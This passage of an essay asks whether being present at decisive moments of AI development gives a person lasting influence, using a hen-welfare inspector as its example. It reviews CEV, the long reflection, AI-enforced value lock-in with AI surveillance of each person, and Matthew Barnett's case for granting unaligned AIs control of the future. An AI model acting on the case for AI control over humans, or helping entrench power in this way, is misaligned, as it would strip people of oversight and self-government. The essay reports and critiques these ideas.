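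The replaceability argument fails most clearly when a job would otherwise stay empty. In that case the inspector makes the difference at all 110 farms, at least until the ministry finds someone else. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values*, a forum post by someone who has worked in government policy, describes where to look for such jobs. A machine learning expert who is willing to work for a government or a small charity will probably find one. People who take unpleasant or badly paid jobs may also find one, though they should first find out why nobody else wants the work. In an emergency such as Covid-19, an official who already has security clearance may get work that nobody else could start in time.

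Advocates of presence can draw their best reply from that last case. If decisions about AI come as quickly as they expect, the few people already in position will be much harder to replace than in normal times. But once AI systems can do an analyst's work, the replacement may be an AI system.

Small differences in skill can also have large effects when the result is all or nothing. A slightly better fundraiser may win a million-dollar gift from a donor who would have given nothing to a less skilled one. The inspector might likewise find the one argument that changes a minister's mind.

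The comparison with the runner-up also leaves out what the runner-up does next. Suppose three equally important posts are open, and the four best candidates, starting with the inspector, would improve 110, 100, 90 and 80 farms. The three people hired improve 300 farms in total if she applies and 270 if she doesn't. She adds 30 because the runner-up takes the second post, the third candidate takes the third, and only the fourth goes without. In general, she adds the difference between what she achieves and what the last person hired would have achieved without her, plus whatever that person achieves elsewhere instead. This holds only if all the employers want what she wants.

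If an inspector wins a drafting post over candidates who don't share her values, her values matter as well as her skill. How much they matter depends on how much discretion the post allows, since an official given detailed instructions will write much the same clause whatever she believes. A rejected rival can also do harm elsewhere. For example, an egg-industry lobbyist who loses the job to her may return to his trade association and fight her clause from there.

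People sometimes use replaceability to excuse harmful work, arguing that someone else would do it anyway. MacAskill argued, for example, that an altruist could take a job as an engineer at a petrochemical company because turning it down would be unlikely to reduce carbon emissions. 80,000 Hours came to reject this reasoning in most cases, pointing out that under most non-consequentialist moral views, it is wrong to shoot someone even if a hitman is about to do so.

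### Whether the future is already written

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, who build AI, argue in *The future of AI is already written* (2025) that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever people choose, individually or together. They compare this to a stream running down into a valley, where barriers can only delay the water. They think fully automated labour will come because it is so much more useful than tools that assist workers, and that the only real choice is whether to hasten it or let others do so.

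Part of their evidence is that inventors often make the same discovery independently. They also cite failed attempts at control, such as the United States' efforts to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s, which collapsed within five years. Of two apparent counterexamples, they argue that countries could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas did the same job for nearly the same price, and that human cloning would take decades or centuries to give a country any real advantage, so one generation of restraint proves little. These explanations are plausible, but they narrow the claim to technologies that offer a quick, overwhelming advantage and have no good substitute, which may well include AI. The writers also have an interest in the conclusion, since they run Mechanize, a company trying to automate the economy, and the essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs.

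Even if Barnett and colleagues are right, the inspector could still make a difference, because roughly the same technology could come with very different rules about hens. A delay they regard as minor could also be long enough for a parliament to pass such rules.

Luke Drago, co-founder of another AI company, Workshop Labs, rejects their view as total determinism. He argues in *Technocalvinism* that people can choose to develop some technologies faster than others. An older case partly supports him. According to MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability*, household refrigerators run on electric motors instead of natural gas because the electric power industry influenced consumers, not because electricity was bound to win. The example shows that human choices can affect a technology's path, but the influence came from a whole industry, so it gives no reason to think that one person's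 choice would have been enough.

In the interview that Hanson quotes, Tegmark objects to convincing people that the outcome is inevitable. He calls this a technique of psychological warfare and says the greatest risk is that people will stop trying. Hanson replies that he sees no agency working to make people underestimate their influence, and that he often sees people overestimate it. Tegmark may be right about the danger of giving up, but that danger is not evidence of how much influence any one person has.

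In *Making AI Inevitable*, the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) describe how the belief that an AI transformation is certain could make itself true. They distinguish this belief from the view that a transformation is only likely, and argue that certainty requires more than technical knowledge can provide, including assumptions about how history works. Similar certainty about technology dates back at least to 1909, when the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from coal output to predict that technological progress would approach "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. A company or state that is sure artificial general intelligence (AGI) is coming has a strong reason to get there first, which gives its rivals a reason to hurry too. If AGI does become inevitable, Fisher and Severini write, this will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

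Their argument is conceptual, and they don't measure how much belief speeds anything up. Some of the economic scepticism they draw on has become less convincing as AI has improved. But the loop they describe depends on how people respond to the prospect of powerful AI, so it could still operate if the believers are right about what AI can do. They think doubt would leave governments, companies and others more room to act. But the inspector's private doubts will not slow a race between companies unless they spread to people who run the companies or can restrain them.

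## The case that reflection should decide, whoever is present

Suppose the sceptics are wrong, and the inspector does end up among a handful of people deciding what a very powerful AI will aim at. People who trust reflection think the group should set up a process by which people can find better values than any of its members now holds, and that she should not write her own views about hens into the AI. If the process worked, it would matter very little who had set it up.

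### Passing the decision on

Nate Soares makes this case in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022), written when he ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk. He thinks a small group will probably have to carry out a "pivotal act", a drastic step that stops anyone from destroying the world with AI. When people ask him, as they often do, whether a small part of humanity should have so much control over the future, he says it should not and that he would prefer a competent worldwide collaboration. Since there isn't one, he thinks the job falls to "whoever happens to find themselves at ground zero".

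Soares calls this situation an enormous moral hazard, because people with enough power to prevent a catastrophe could also use it to remake the world as they like. He thinks doing nothing would end in disaster, but he also rejects shaping the future to suit himself. He writes that it would have been a tragedy if the Romans had permanently fixed their morals two thousand years ago, and that the same would be true of a modern society. He argues that the group should first make the world safe from AI, then hand the question of what to do with the future to a process that allows moral growth. He thinks much of the difficulty disappears if nobody makes lasting decisions until the emergency is over, and nobody rushes them afterwards.

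He thinks failure to align AI is by far the most likely outcome, but he is much more hopeful about this handover if alignment succeeds. Solving alignment would take unusual competence and sanity, which he believes tend to go with a willingness to give up power. As far as he knows, all serious alignment researchers are trying to avoid imposing their own values. But this is his impression of his colleagues in 2022, and the people who end up in control may be executives or ministers. Many very capable people in history have also kept power once they had it.

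One reader shared Soares's dislike of lock-in but worried that a future free to change its values is also free to allow torture. The inspector faces a milder form of the same problem. If she leaves every question open, that includes whether farmers may keep hens in cages.

### Extrapolated volition

Soares avoids describing a particular process, because he finds that people mistake any specific plan for one more political faction. The best-known plan is in Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, because Fred would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was. He proposes that a superintelligent AI should work out the volition of everyone alive, including on moral questions.

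The AI would model people's minds and estimate what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. It would act on these predicted wishes where they strongly agreed, and leave people's options open where they scattered or conflicted. A strong, settled wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%. Preventing something would take less agreement than bringing it about, though Yudkowsky was unsure, even before he had finished the text, whether these rules belonged in the first version. He meant the scheme only as a starting point. Its main purpose is to find out what arrangement people would want, and it could replace itself with a legislature, a constitution or nothing at all.

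Yudkowsky thinks the programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else. He imagines advising al-Qaeda programmers who are building a superintelligence and fear making a terrible mistake. He would tell them not to trust their present beliefs and to include the whole world. They would give him the same advice, so he ought to take it. The inspector can apply the same test by asking what she would want an egg-industry lobbyist to do in her place.

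The plan works only if engineers can make an AI reliably pursue such a complicated goal, which Yudkowsky considers a harder problem than choosing the goal. The AI also has to predict accurately what people would conclude on reflection, preferably without simulating them in so much detail that the simulations become people. Those conclusions must also agree enough. If they don't, he wants the attempt to fail visibly and safely. He admits that 80% of humanity might be selfish even on reflection and vote to exclude the other 20%. He refuses to write in a bill of rights to prevent this, because then the programmers would be deciding for everyone.

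Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, treats it as far too difficult for anyone's first superintelligence. In this account, the first system should carry out a limited task that gets humanity out of immediate danger, and the people involved could agree in advance to try extrapolated volition next.

### The long reflection

MacAskill wants people to do the reflecting themselves. In 80,000 Hours' *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (2018), he describes a "long reflection" that begins once humanity has reduced the risk of extinction to almost nothing and has far better technology and knowledge than today. For tens of thousands of years, people would study what is actually of value, without settling the stars or committing civilisation to one path. He imagines perhaps 10 billion people working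 on this for 10,000 years, which is 0.001% of humanity's future if humanity lasts a billion years.

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord places the long reflection after humanity has survived a period of constant danger. *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, by Stocker, explains that Ord believes this period began in 1945 and that humanity has a one in six chance of extinction this century, compared with one in a hundred in the last. Soares endorses the idea but would prefer a short reflection if that is enough. He thinks AI systems or digital copies of human minds could do much of the thinking quickly.

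The plan needs a truce, lasting about twice as long as writing has existed, during which no country, company or sect could seize the resources of space or impose its own answer. An authority strong enough to enforce it might also be strong enough to end the debate. Yudkowsky's scheme needs no such truce, because the AI would predict the outcome of reflection instead of waiting for it, but people would then have to trust the prediction. MacAskill would let AI supply arguments but leave the final judgement to people.

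### Whose wishes count

If a process gives everyone alive an equal say, the inspector's share is about one in eight billion. If she dies in 2035 and the process begins in 2045, she has no share, so surviving those ten years gains her about one eight-billionth of the decision.

Yudkowsky would start with the people alive at the time and let them decide whether to include chimpanzees. The Arbital article counts young children, tribes who have never heard of AI, and any cryonics patients doctors could still revive, since all of them may live in the resulting future and it would be unfair to ignore them. It leaves out the dead because they can't withdraw their political support and because "everyone alive" is an easy line to agree on. The living can still add a dead person, such as the physicist Leo Szilard, if most of them would on reflection want to.

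Arbital's rule changes the value of cryonics. In the earlier example, the inspector would be revived too late to affect anything. Under the rule, she would have a full share while still in storage, provided that revival was possible. However, $80,000 is a high price for a share of one eight-billionth.

Animals' wishes aren't counted either, partly because they might be horrifying when extrapolated. But Arbital's account suggests that human defenders could still protect animals. Few people would gain much from hurting animals in a world with superintelligence, so a small minority who strongly objected should prevail. If 1% of humanity strongly objected, the hens would have 80 million defenders, and the inspector's death would reduce that number by one.

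If the process included the dead, she would be one of more than 100 billion people and would keep her tiny share whether or not she survived. If it also included future generations, her share still wouldn't depend on her survival, but it might be far smaller. The long reflection has no fixed set of participants. If 10 billion people were alive at any time and each lived for a century, a trillion would take part over 10,000 years, and the generation alive at the start would make up 1% of them. In 2026 MacAskill still treated the distribution of power among humans, AIs and future generations as an open question, according to *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, a summary of an interview with him.

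A commenter on the Arbital article doubts that giving equal weight to every living person is such an obvious choice. Someone rich might propose weighting people by their current influence, and a traditionalist might include everyone who has ever lived. The rule is meant to avoid a fight, but it would also greatly reduce the influence of nearly every researcher, investor and regulator involved. This objection is serious because those people are the best able to block the plan.

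The article would also give contributors to the project a veto. Their extrapolated wishes, weighted by how much each had contributed, would decide whether the result for all humanity was too horrible to carry out, but could not change that result. If the inspector were one of 10,000 equal contributors, her share of the veto would be 800,000 times her share of the main decision. So under this version of the plan, working on the project would give her far more influence than merely being alive.

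### Whether reflection brings people together

The starting values of whoever is present would not matter only if people converged as they reflected. Soares guesses that extrapolating his own wishes would give almost the same result as extrapolating everyone's, because on reflection he would choose to consult everyone. This requires only that whoever is in charge would want to share the decision, even if people disagree about what is good. Yudkowsky adds that many disagreements rest on factual mistakes, and that hatreds tend to cancel out while goodwill adds up. If two peoples hate each other, their wishes conflict, but the wishes of someone who loves both can combine with either side's.

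In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse argue against relying on people to converge on what is good. They wrote it for Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI. A surprising number of people who read their drafts thought that even a global dictator would, in the right conditions, work out what was truly good and bring most of it about. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is unlikely. They assume that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, so even modest disagreements could lose most of it.

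People agree that health and wealth are important, but these are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of both, people will disagree about what to use them for. Someone who values only pleasure might aim for undifferentiated bliss, which would look worthless to someone who wants people to get what they prefer. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and their views may diverge as they do more, just as two walkers who set off from the same spot are close together after ten metres but may be far apart after a hundred miles.

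Past moral progress gives the inspector little reassurance, because much of it came from people campaigning for themselves. Chickens cannot strike or protest, and people kill about 200 million of them a day. Forethought can point out that the treatment of farmed animals has become much worse since 1900, when factory farming did not exist.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's main argument applies whether or not moral truths exist independently of what anyone thinks. If they do, they may be so strange that people decline to act on them, or avoid learning them. If they don't, people who start from different values and reflect in different ways have no particular reason to reach the same views. Even two people who both became classical utilitarians, and so wanted to maximise happiness, could disagree about which experiences were best and which physical structures produced them most efficiently.

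People may also not want to follow their wiser selves. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that most would reject the idea, expect their views to survive reflection unchanged, or see their idealised self as alien and undesirable. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explores this worry in *On the limits of idealized values*. Good advice from AI may not help, since politicians already tend to choose advisers who share their outlook. Having more money doesn't reliably make people generous either. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, about 6% of what their wealth would earn at a 5% return.

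These arguments weaken the hope of reaching the best possible future more than they weaken the inspector's more modest hopes. People could disagree forever about the finest kinds of experience and still agree that cages are cruel. But if they don't care about hens to begin with, the case for convergence doesn't guarantee that reflection will make them care. A weaker version of the long reflection also remains possible, because people with different values might agree to hold it even if they never agreed on its conclusion.

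### Trade between people who still disagree

MacAskill and Moorhouse think people are most likely to reach a very good future if a minority discovers what is good and trades with everyone else. They compare this minority to a multimillionaire who wants every Roman coin that shows Julius Caesar. He may acquire most of them with a small fraction of the world's wealth, because other people want them less. In the same way, people with ordinary moral views might get the utopia they want in the Milky Way while utilitarians fill the other galaxies. The minority could be as small as one in a million, or about 8,000 people today.

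Suppose ending cages would make everyone else lose 1 unit of what they want and would give the inspector and her allies 50 units. If her side gave the others anything between 1 and 50 units in return, both sides would be better off. But her allies must have something to trade. Hens have nothing to offer, so they depend on someone with resources choosing to use those resources to help them. Trade also gives people influence in proportion to their wealth and power, whereas extrapolated volition would give each person an equal share. Trade therefore restores some of the value of being alive and well placed when the bargaining happens, although other animal advocates could bargain just as well.

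Trade can also go badly wrong if some people threaten to do harm. In a note added to the Arbital article in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted an objection from Thomas Cederborg to one way of combining people's wishes. In that scheme, representatives of different views bargain, and if they fail to agree, one person chosen at random becomes dictator. Suppose 1% of people truly want to create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell would be 100 times as bad as a good future would be good. If the talks broke down, everyone else could expect

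*0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01*

Everyone else would prefer a future worth nothing to them over hell, so the 1% could demand almost everything in return for not creating hell. Trade would need rules against this kind of extortion, and somebody would have to enforce them.

Even with these difficulties, the essay's arguments made MacAskill more optimistic overall. He had thought the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1% of what it might be, and he now puts it at 5 to 10%.

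### Who sets up the process

People must still start any of these processes, choose who takes part, decide what counts as reflection and stop anyone from seizing control in the meantime. Yudkowsky concedes that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." He would let the programmers try perhaps three definitions of extrapolated volition if the first gave unacceptable results, and he counts that choice as about 1.6 bits (log₂ 3) of influence over the future. He would also let them switch the system off before its final launch, but never steer it. They might appoint a "Last Judge" to look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. That single bit would give one person a veto over the plan. The Arbital article imagines ancient Greeks carrying out such a check and recoiling from a future without glorious deaths in battle.

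The problem remains even if the people in charge intend to give up power. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) points out that whoever builds a superintelligence must decide whom it will obey. If the system is powerful enough, its builders will at some point determine what happens to the world. They may then give power back to a government or the public, but that will be their decision too.

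MacAskill compares the task to the United States Constitutional Convention of 1787, which fixed a way of making decisions and left room for experiment. The convention also shows how those present can write their values into the procedure. The 55 delegates, none of whom represented enslaved people, forbade any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress ban the import of slaves. A critic in Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* similarly complains that MacAskill's own movement has claimed the authority to legislate for humanity without asking for its consent.

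Founders can limit their own influence by making their rules expire. Forethought cites Thomas Jefferson, who thought every constitution and law should lapse after 19 years. It also describes Intelsat, the multilateral project that built the first global communications satellite network. Its founders signed interim agreements, began negotiating permanent ones five years later, and brought those into force four years after that. Other countries joined more readily because the first terms were temporary. The inspector could press for the same kind of clause in a treaty on AI, but to be consistent she would have to accept an expiry date on her own rules about hens.

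The founding group could be governments rather than a few people in a laboratory. One commenter replying to Soares noted that Britain proposed a ban on biological weapons in 1968 and countries signed it four years later, in 1972. Another thought governments might have only one to five years between the first AI systems that match top scientists and systems that leave them far behind. Diplomats might manage to set up the process in five years, but if they had only one, the job would probably fall to whoever already controlled the technology.

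Soares says that if people do this job correctly, it shouldn't matter who does it. On that view, the inspector could give up her place to anyone who would hand the decision on, even someone who had never thought about hens. Her presence would matter if the next candidate meant to keep the power. She would then need enough authority to insist on the handover and enough restraint to hand over the power herself.

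## Whether the values present at the start will last

A founding group can write its own values, or a procedure for revising them, into the first powerful AI, but these matter in the long run only if later people keep them. This is the last of the five factors, the share of a change that lasts. Suppose the inspector gets a clause on hens into the first treaty on AI, and each later generation is as likely to repeal it as to keep it. Its chance of surviving ten generations is 1 in 2¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. If AI systems enforced the treaty and the chance of repeal fell to one in a million per generation, the clause would probably last for more than half a million generations.

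If AI enforced the clause, the people present at the start would have more influence than anyone born later, and a critic born in 2100 could do almost nothing to change it. Without AI enforcement, the inspector's influence would fade, and people born in 2100 would have their own chance to influence what happens. She might still think the effort worthwhile, because a clause that lasted thirty years could spare billions of birds, but she could not claim a special chance to shape the whole future.

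### Holding a goal fixed

The most detailed argument that values could last is Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They argue that an institution built on such AI could pursue almost any goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They claim only that this is feasible, and say much less about whether anyone would do it.

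The institution would first have to preserve its goal. Writing is not enough, since nobody can ask the authors of the Bible what they think of a new technology. An AI, however, could discuss difficult cases with the founders at length, and the institution could then store the whole system. Computers can also correct copying errors. If each copy has a one in 1,000 chance of holding a wrong digit at a given place, and three copies vote, the chance that the majority is wrong is

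*3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³, or about 3 in a million*

With five copies it is about one in 100 million, but only if the errors are independent. An earthquake can destroy every copy in a building, so the institution would keep copies on several continents and replace any it lost.

An institution trying to lock in its values would also need someone to carry them out. Past rulers depended on soldiers and officials with wishes of their own, and on heirs who might change course. AI systems could do all these jobs. Nobody has yet solved the alignment problem, but Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in requires only an easier version of it, because human-level AI would be enough and an institution without serious rivals could ban competing systems and take as long as it liked to check its own.

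Even a perfectly stored goal might drift, because a system that acts in the world has to learn, and learning may change its goals. The main remedy is to keep an untouched copy of the original system. To decide a hard case, the institution would start several fresh copies, give each the evidence in a different order and let them argue. One such case might be whether "distress" in the inspector's clause can apply to a bird bred to feel no pain. If the copies' verdicts depended on the order of the evidence, that would be a warning of drift. Fresh copies could also examine systems that had been running for years and reset any that had strayed. If a question kept causing trouble, a cautious institution could settle on a tolerable answer and keep its systems away from the subject. It could even halt all philosophy, though a value would then survive only because nobody could examine it.

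The argument about defence depends on the institution starting with uncontested military and economic power. Large asteroids do most of their global damage by filling the air with dust that blocks sunlight, which would matter little to machines running on nuclear power. Rebels would face loyal AI systems that far outnumbered them. In 2022, processors with roughly the computing power of a human brain, or more, cost about $10 an hour to rent, so having an AI system watch each person constantly would have cost about $88,000 per person per year. The price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 each decade. At that rate, the same surveillance would cost between $300 and $15,000 after ten years. Finnveden and colleagues think much less surveillance would probably be enough.

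Several things could still break such an institution. An attack on its computers might reach every copy at once. Its systems might drift without any test detecting it, and Finnveden and colleagues admit that they cannot rule out every source of drift. Usable energy will eventually run out. The institution might also meet stronger aliens, though the models Finnveden and colleagues cite put first contact billions of years away. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because a society could achieve that by giving up growth and new technology. Leaving aliens aside, they think it is more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years.

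### Why it could happen within a lifetime

The possibility of lock-in gives people alive now special influence only if lock-in is unusually likely in their lifetimes. If a society has a fixed chance each year of settling into a state it will never leave, it will almost certainly do so eventually. At 0.1% a year, the probability is 63% after 1,000 years and over 99% after 5,000. But it is only 4% over the inspector's next forty years, so the people with the decisive influence would probably live in the far future.

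In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that the outcome is path-dependent, meaning that it depends on earlier events that could easily have gone differently. He looks for effects that last for a good part of civilisation's existence and make the future predictably better or worse. Predictability matters for the inspector because a permanent change is no use to her if she can't tell whether it will help hens. Path dependence is a looser idea than the lock-in Robin Hanson attributes to him in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a critical review of his 2022 book. Lock-in there means that the values controlling actions stop changing. Under path dependence, values could keep changing and still end up somewhere different because of who held power at the start.

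MacAskill thinks history could settle into a lasting state, even though it has been in constant flux so far. He compares it to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always leaves the ball in one slot. He expects AGI to speed up invention so much that several technologies for controlling the future arrive within years or decades of one another.

An AI-enforced institution like the one Finnveden and colleagues describe is one of these. A dominant country could use one to uphold its constitution. For Americans, this would be rather like being able to ask James Madison what he meant. Two countries could enforce a treaty this way if each could inspect the other's systems. Such agreements might prevent wars, but MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that they could persist even if both parties came to regret them.

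A government could secure power indefinitely in stages. If it were sure of ten years in office, it could use them to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". It requires the risk of losing power to fall from one term to the next. With a constant 10% risk per term, the government would have a 35% chance of surviving ten such terms, or about 10,000 years, and that chance would keep falling towards zero. If the risk started at 10% and halved each term, the government would have about an 81% chance of lasting indefinitely.

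MacAskill thinks the American founders might turn out to have achieved something similar. Their constitution has helped liberal values survive for over 250 years. If the United States reaches superintelligence first and builds AI institutions on those values, the founders will have influenced the far future. Madison died in 1836, so a person can have lasting influence without living to see the technology that secures it.

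### Power-holders who do not die

If people could live very long lives, they could influence the distant future more directly, by still being alive and in power when it came. MacAskill imagines that Stalin had been able to upload his mind in the 1950s, or train an AI to imitate him closely, and had then filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Medicine that stopped ageing could also keep a biological ruler in power.

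It is unclear how much death has limited rulers so far. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, unpublished when they wrote, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing, presumably because most lose power in some other way first. But loyal AI soldiers would make coups much harder, so longer lives would matter more in a regime that had such soldiers.

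The inspector would need both a long life and a position. If treatments for ageing arrive in 2060 while she is retired, she may spend centuries under rules she cannot change. If she is a minister at the time, she might never have to give up her post. Anyone without a position by then might wait indefinitely for one, because junior people usually rise when senior ones retire or die.

Values could also persist even if people kept dying. MacAskill expects most future minds to be AI systems whose preferences somebody has chosen, and parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator whose subjects were designed to approve of him would not need to spy on them. Moral progress might also stop in free societies. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older generations die, and if moral progress works the same way, parents who designed their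 children to agree with them would stop it. People might also edit their own minds. A believer could make his faith immune to evidence, and the inspector could make sure she always cared about hens, though she could then never discover if she was wrong about them.

The same tools might make values less stable. People who can rewrite their preferences may enjoy doing so repeatedly, and a group that has fixed its goals may lose to a more adaptable one. MacAskill's case therefore also depends on competition dying down. That could happen if a single power dominated the world, if people ran out of major technologies to invent, or if defence became so much easier than attack that everyone could keep what they had. In that last case, the first groups to claim star systems might hold them indefinitely. He estimates that sending small spacecraft to every star in the galaxy, and to other galaxies,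 would take only minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output.

He expects the variance in the value of the future, or how widely the possible outcomes differ in value, to fall by about a third this century, mostly because of events other than human extinction or an AI takeover. If this personal estimate is right, about two thirds of the variance will remain for later people to resolve. He still does not want anyone to lock in today's values, as he told Wiblin of 80,000 Hours in February 2026.

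### Later generations of AI

Matthew Barnett, who argued with two co-writers that AI's future is already written, doubts that the first AI systems smarter than people will settle which values last. Even if engineers align those systems, the systems will help to build others, which will build more. Wherever different agents compete, some kinds spread at the expense of others, and what the typical agent wants changes over time. This was true before humans existed, and Barnett sees no reason for it to stop after one generation of aligned AI. Solving alignment could still be very important, but it might only postpone the loss of human values.

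A common reply is that the first aligned systems would act to stop this drift. Whoever controlled most of the computing power could prevent unwanted successors, and several such groups could do so together if they wanted the same thing. They might use the methods of testing and resetting that Finnveden and colleagues describe. Barnett accepts that a strong enough force could stop the drift, but he thinks a strict, permanent global regime that suppressed cultural, biological and artificial evolution might be worse than the drift.

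The two sides disagree mainly about whether anyone will have enough control to stop selection, and would want to use it. If nobody does, an insider who helps align the first generation of AI systems delays the effects of selection for people alive at the time. The delay may be long, but the next generation of engineers would have to do the work again, and being there first would give her no lasting advantage over them.

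### Later generations of people

Barnett also challenges people who want to delay AI to protect human values. Everyone alive today will grow old and die, and people with somewhat different values will replace them. A century's delay might preserve the human species, but the wishes of people now living would disappear with them, as every previous generation's have. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he writes that he would grant unaligned AIs some control of the future, just as he would grant it to human children who do not share his exact values. He considers it largely arbitrary, from an impartial moral perspective, to favour human values over those of AIs.

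He also counts the people who would die during a delay. In one of his examples, a ten-year pause cuts the risk of an AI catastrophe from 2% to 1%. At about 68 million deaths a year, 680 million people would die during the pause, or around 8% of everyone alive. He assumes that medicine developed by AI could have saved them. Like Bostrom's timing model, the calculation leaves out future generations. The result also depends on the size of the risk. If the pause cut the risk from 20% to 10%, it would save more of the people now alive than would die during it.

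Critics reply that gradual cultural change and sudden replacement differ in kind. People's values usually change because they become richer, hear new arguments or live among others who disagree, and older people have some say in what happens. An AI that overthrew humanity might have picked up its goals while training to predict text or increase a company's share price, without anyone having argued for those goals or agreed to them. One critic compared Barnett's reasoning to telling a ten-year-old that it hardly matters whether a car hits her, since she will be a different person at thirty. Barnett thought a 90-year-old would be a better comparison, because if human values are going to drift beyond recognition in any case, losing them early matters much less.

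The critics also argue that children share their parents' genes and much of their culture, so each generation passes on a large part of what it cares about. Barnett answers that AI systems will not be random minds either, because people will train them on human writing. This is reasonable, but a system that talks like a person might use power quite differently. MacAskill grants something close to Barnett's starting point, that an AI takeover would probably lead to an AI civilisation and not an empty universe. Anyone who thinks a takeover would be bad in the long term therefore has to judge that civilisation worse than a human one, and MacAskill suspects most people would.

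The inspector has a reason to be wary of both sides, because the values that children inherit from their parents include an acceptance of factory farming. Preserving average human values could keep hens in cages. She needs other people to change their minds, and gradual change gives her allies time to persuade them. A delay could therefore help her even if it preserved nobody's present values, including her own. A sudden takeover by AI would not give her that chance, unless the AI cared about hens.

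### Early choices and later revolts

The Forethought papers concentrate on what powerful actors could do, while Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) considers how the rest of society might respond. Jedlička criticises scenarios of "gradual disempowerment", in which people slowly lose control to AI with little resistance. He argues that early choices constrain later ones, but organised conflict can still change the direction.

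Jedlička takes his examples of path dependence from railways. In Britain, the Gauge Act of 1846 settled a commercial dispute over the width of the track. The United States had more than twenty incompatible gauges before the Civil War, and the Union's victory helped to make one of them the standard. Choices like these often last because people have built equipment and routines around them, even if another choice would have been technically better. Jedlička expects AI to carry similar "foundational imprints", traces of early decisions about training data, rules of behaviour and who may use a model. If a company's first guide to its AI's behaviour mentioned animals, the company might keep copying the passage into new versions for years rather than start again.

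A railway gauge lasts only while changing it costs more than people would gain, so a large enough gain can lead people to replace it. An AI-enforced constitution would be harder to change because its defenders would resist no matter what they had to give up.

Jedlička also thinks the expectation of powerful AI may transform society before the technology arrives. He calls this a "social singularity", a sudden break in social life that occurs when people act as if the decisive threshold were already close or inevitable. It happens when enough of them do so to change how AI is developed or governed. Workers who expect to lose their jobs might form a movement strong enough to stop the technology. The movement might also fail, and a government that crushed it could entrench the existing order for decades, or permanently. For the inspector, the result could depend more on which movement she joined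 than on whether she worked at a frontier company.

He expects the United States, the European Union and China to follow different paths because their institutions differ. This matters for lock-in because Finnveden and colleagues assume one dominant institution in their argument about defence. MacAskill thinks a single country or alliance will probably get far ahead, because even a small lead can become decisive when growth keeps accelerating. If several powers stay roughly equal, each could still lock in values at home, but global lock-in would require treaties or very strong defences.

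Jedlička offers his historical cases as analogies and gives no probabilities, so they provide little basis for saying how long an imprint would last. But he does give a reason to doubt that societies simply become more rigid with age, since on his account a large enough upheaval could make them malleable again. MacAskill's 2022 book compares the present to molten glass, which can take many shapes until it cools. Crooked Timber calls the claims behind this comparison contentious, including the claim that history tends to start out malleable and become rigid later.

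### What observations would favour each side

Successive AI models already provide some weak evidence. *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (2026) compared older and newer models from four companies on traits for which a high score counts as a fault. The newer models scored lower in 26 of 30 comparisons, but the companies' ranking stayed the same, which fits the idea of a lasting imprint. *The Moving Target* (2026) found less continuity in open chat models. Across 40 comparisons between neighbouring generations, trustworthiness scores changed by an average of 8 percentage points, and nearly half of the changes were for the worse.

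In both cases, people had made the newer models and may have intended some of the changes, whereas Barnett's prediction is about AI systems that build their own successors. *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (2026) comes slightly closer to this. In its experiment, eight models wrote the text used to train the next generation, over five generations. Giving one model a dominant share of the writing slowed the drift more than it controlled its direction. But the experiment measured changes in text, which may be weak evidence about goals. In a better test, researchers would give a model a clear aim, let it train many generations of successors under competition, and check whether the last of them still pursued that aim in unfamiliar situations. Finnveden and colleagues' view would become more credible if those successors usually did, and Barnett's would if they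 strayed despite testing and resets.

Values might also become fixed without any government intending it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models populations that use AI frequently while their norms change, and warns that values may lock in if developers align AI once and do not adapt it afterwards. This result comes from a model, but researchers could look for the effect by tracking whether moral attitudes change more slowly among people who consult AI daily than among similar people who rarely do.

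In politics, the strongest sign of lock-in would be a government that put AI systems in charge of its police and army, under rules that later governments could not amend. Other signs would be a treaty enforced by AI with no expiry date, or a widening lead for one country. Barnett's and Jedlička's views would be better supported if elections and protests kept forcing companies to rewrite their systems' rules, or if rival powers remained about equal.

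The argument about children depends on a comparison that researchers could make now. They could ask parents, their adult children and several AI systems to judge moral problems that none of them had met before, and measure whose answers were closest to the parents'. Some of the problems should be about hens, to cover the inspector's case. If the AI systems matched the parents about as well as the children did, and acted on those judgements when they had real authority, it would be harder to object that AI is a stranger in a way that children are not.

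## What happens when an important person is suddenly gone

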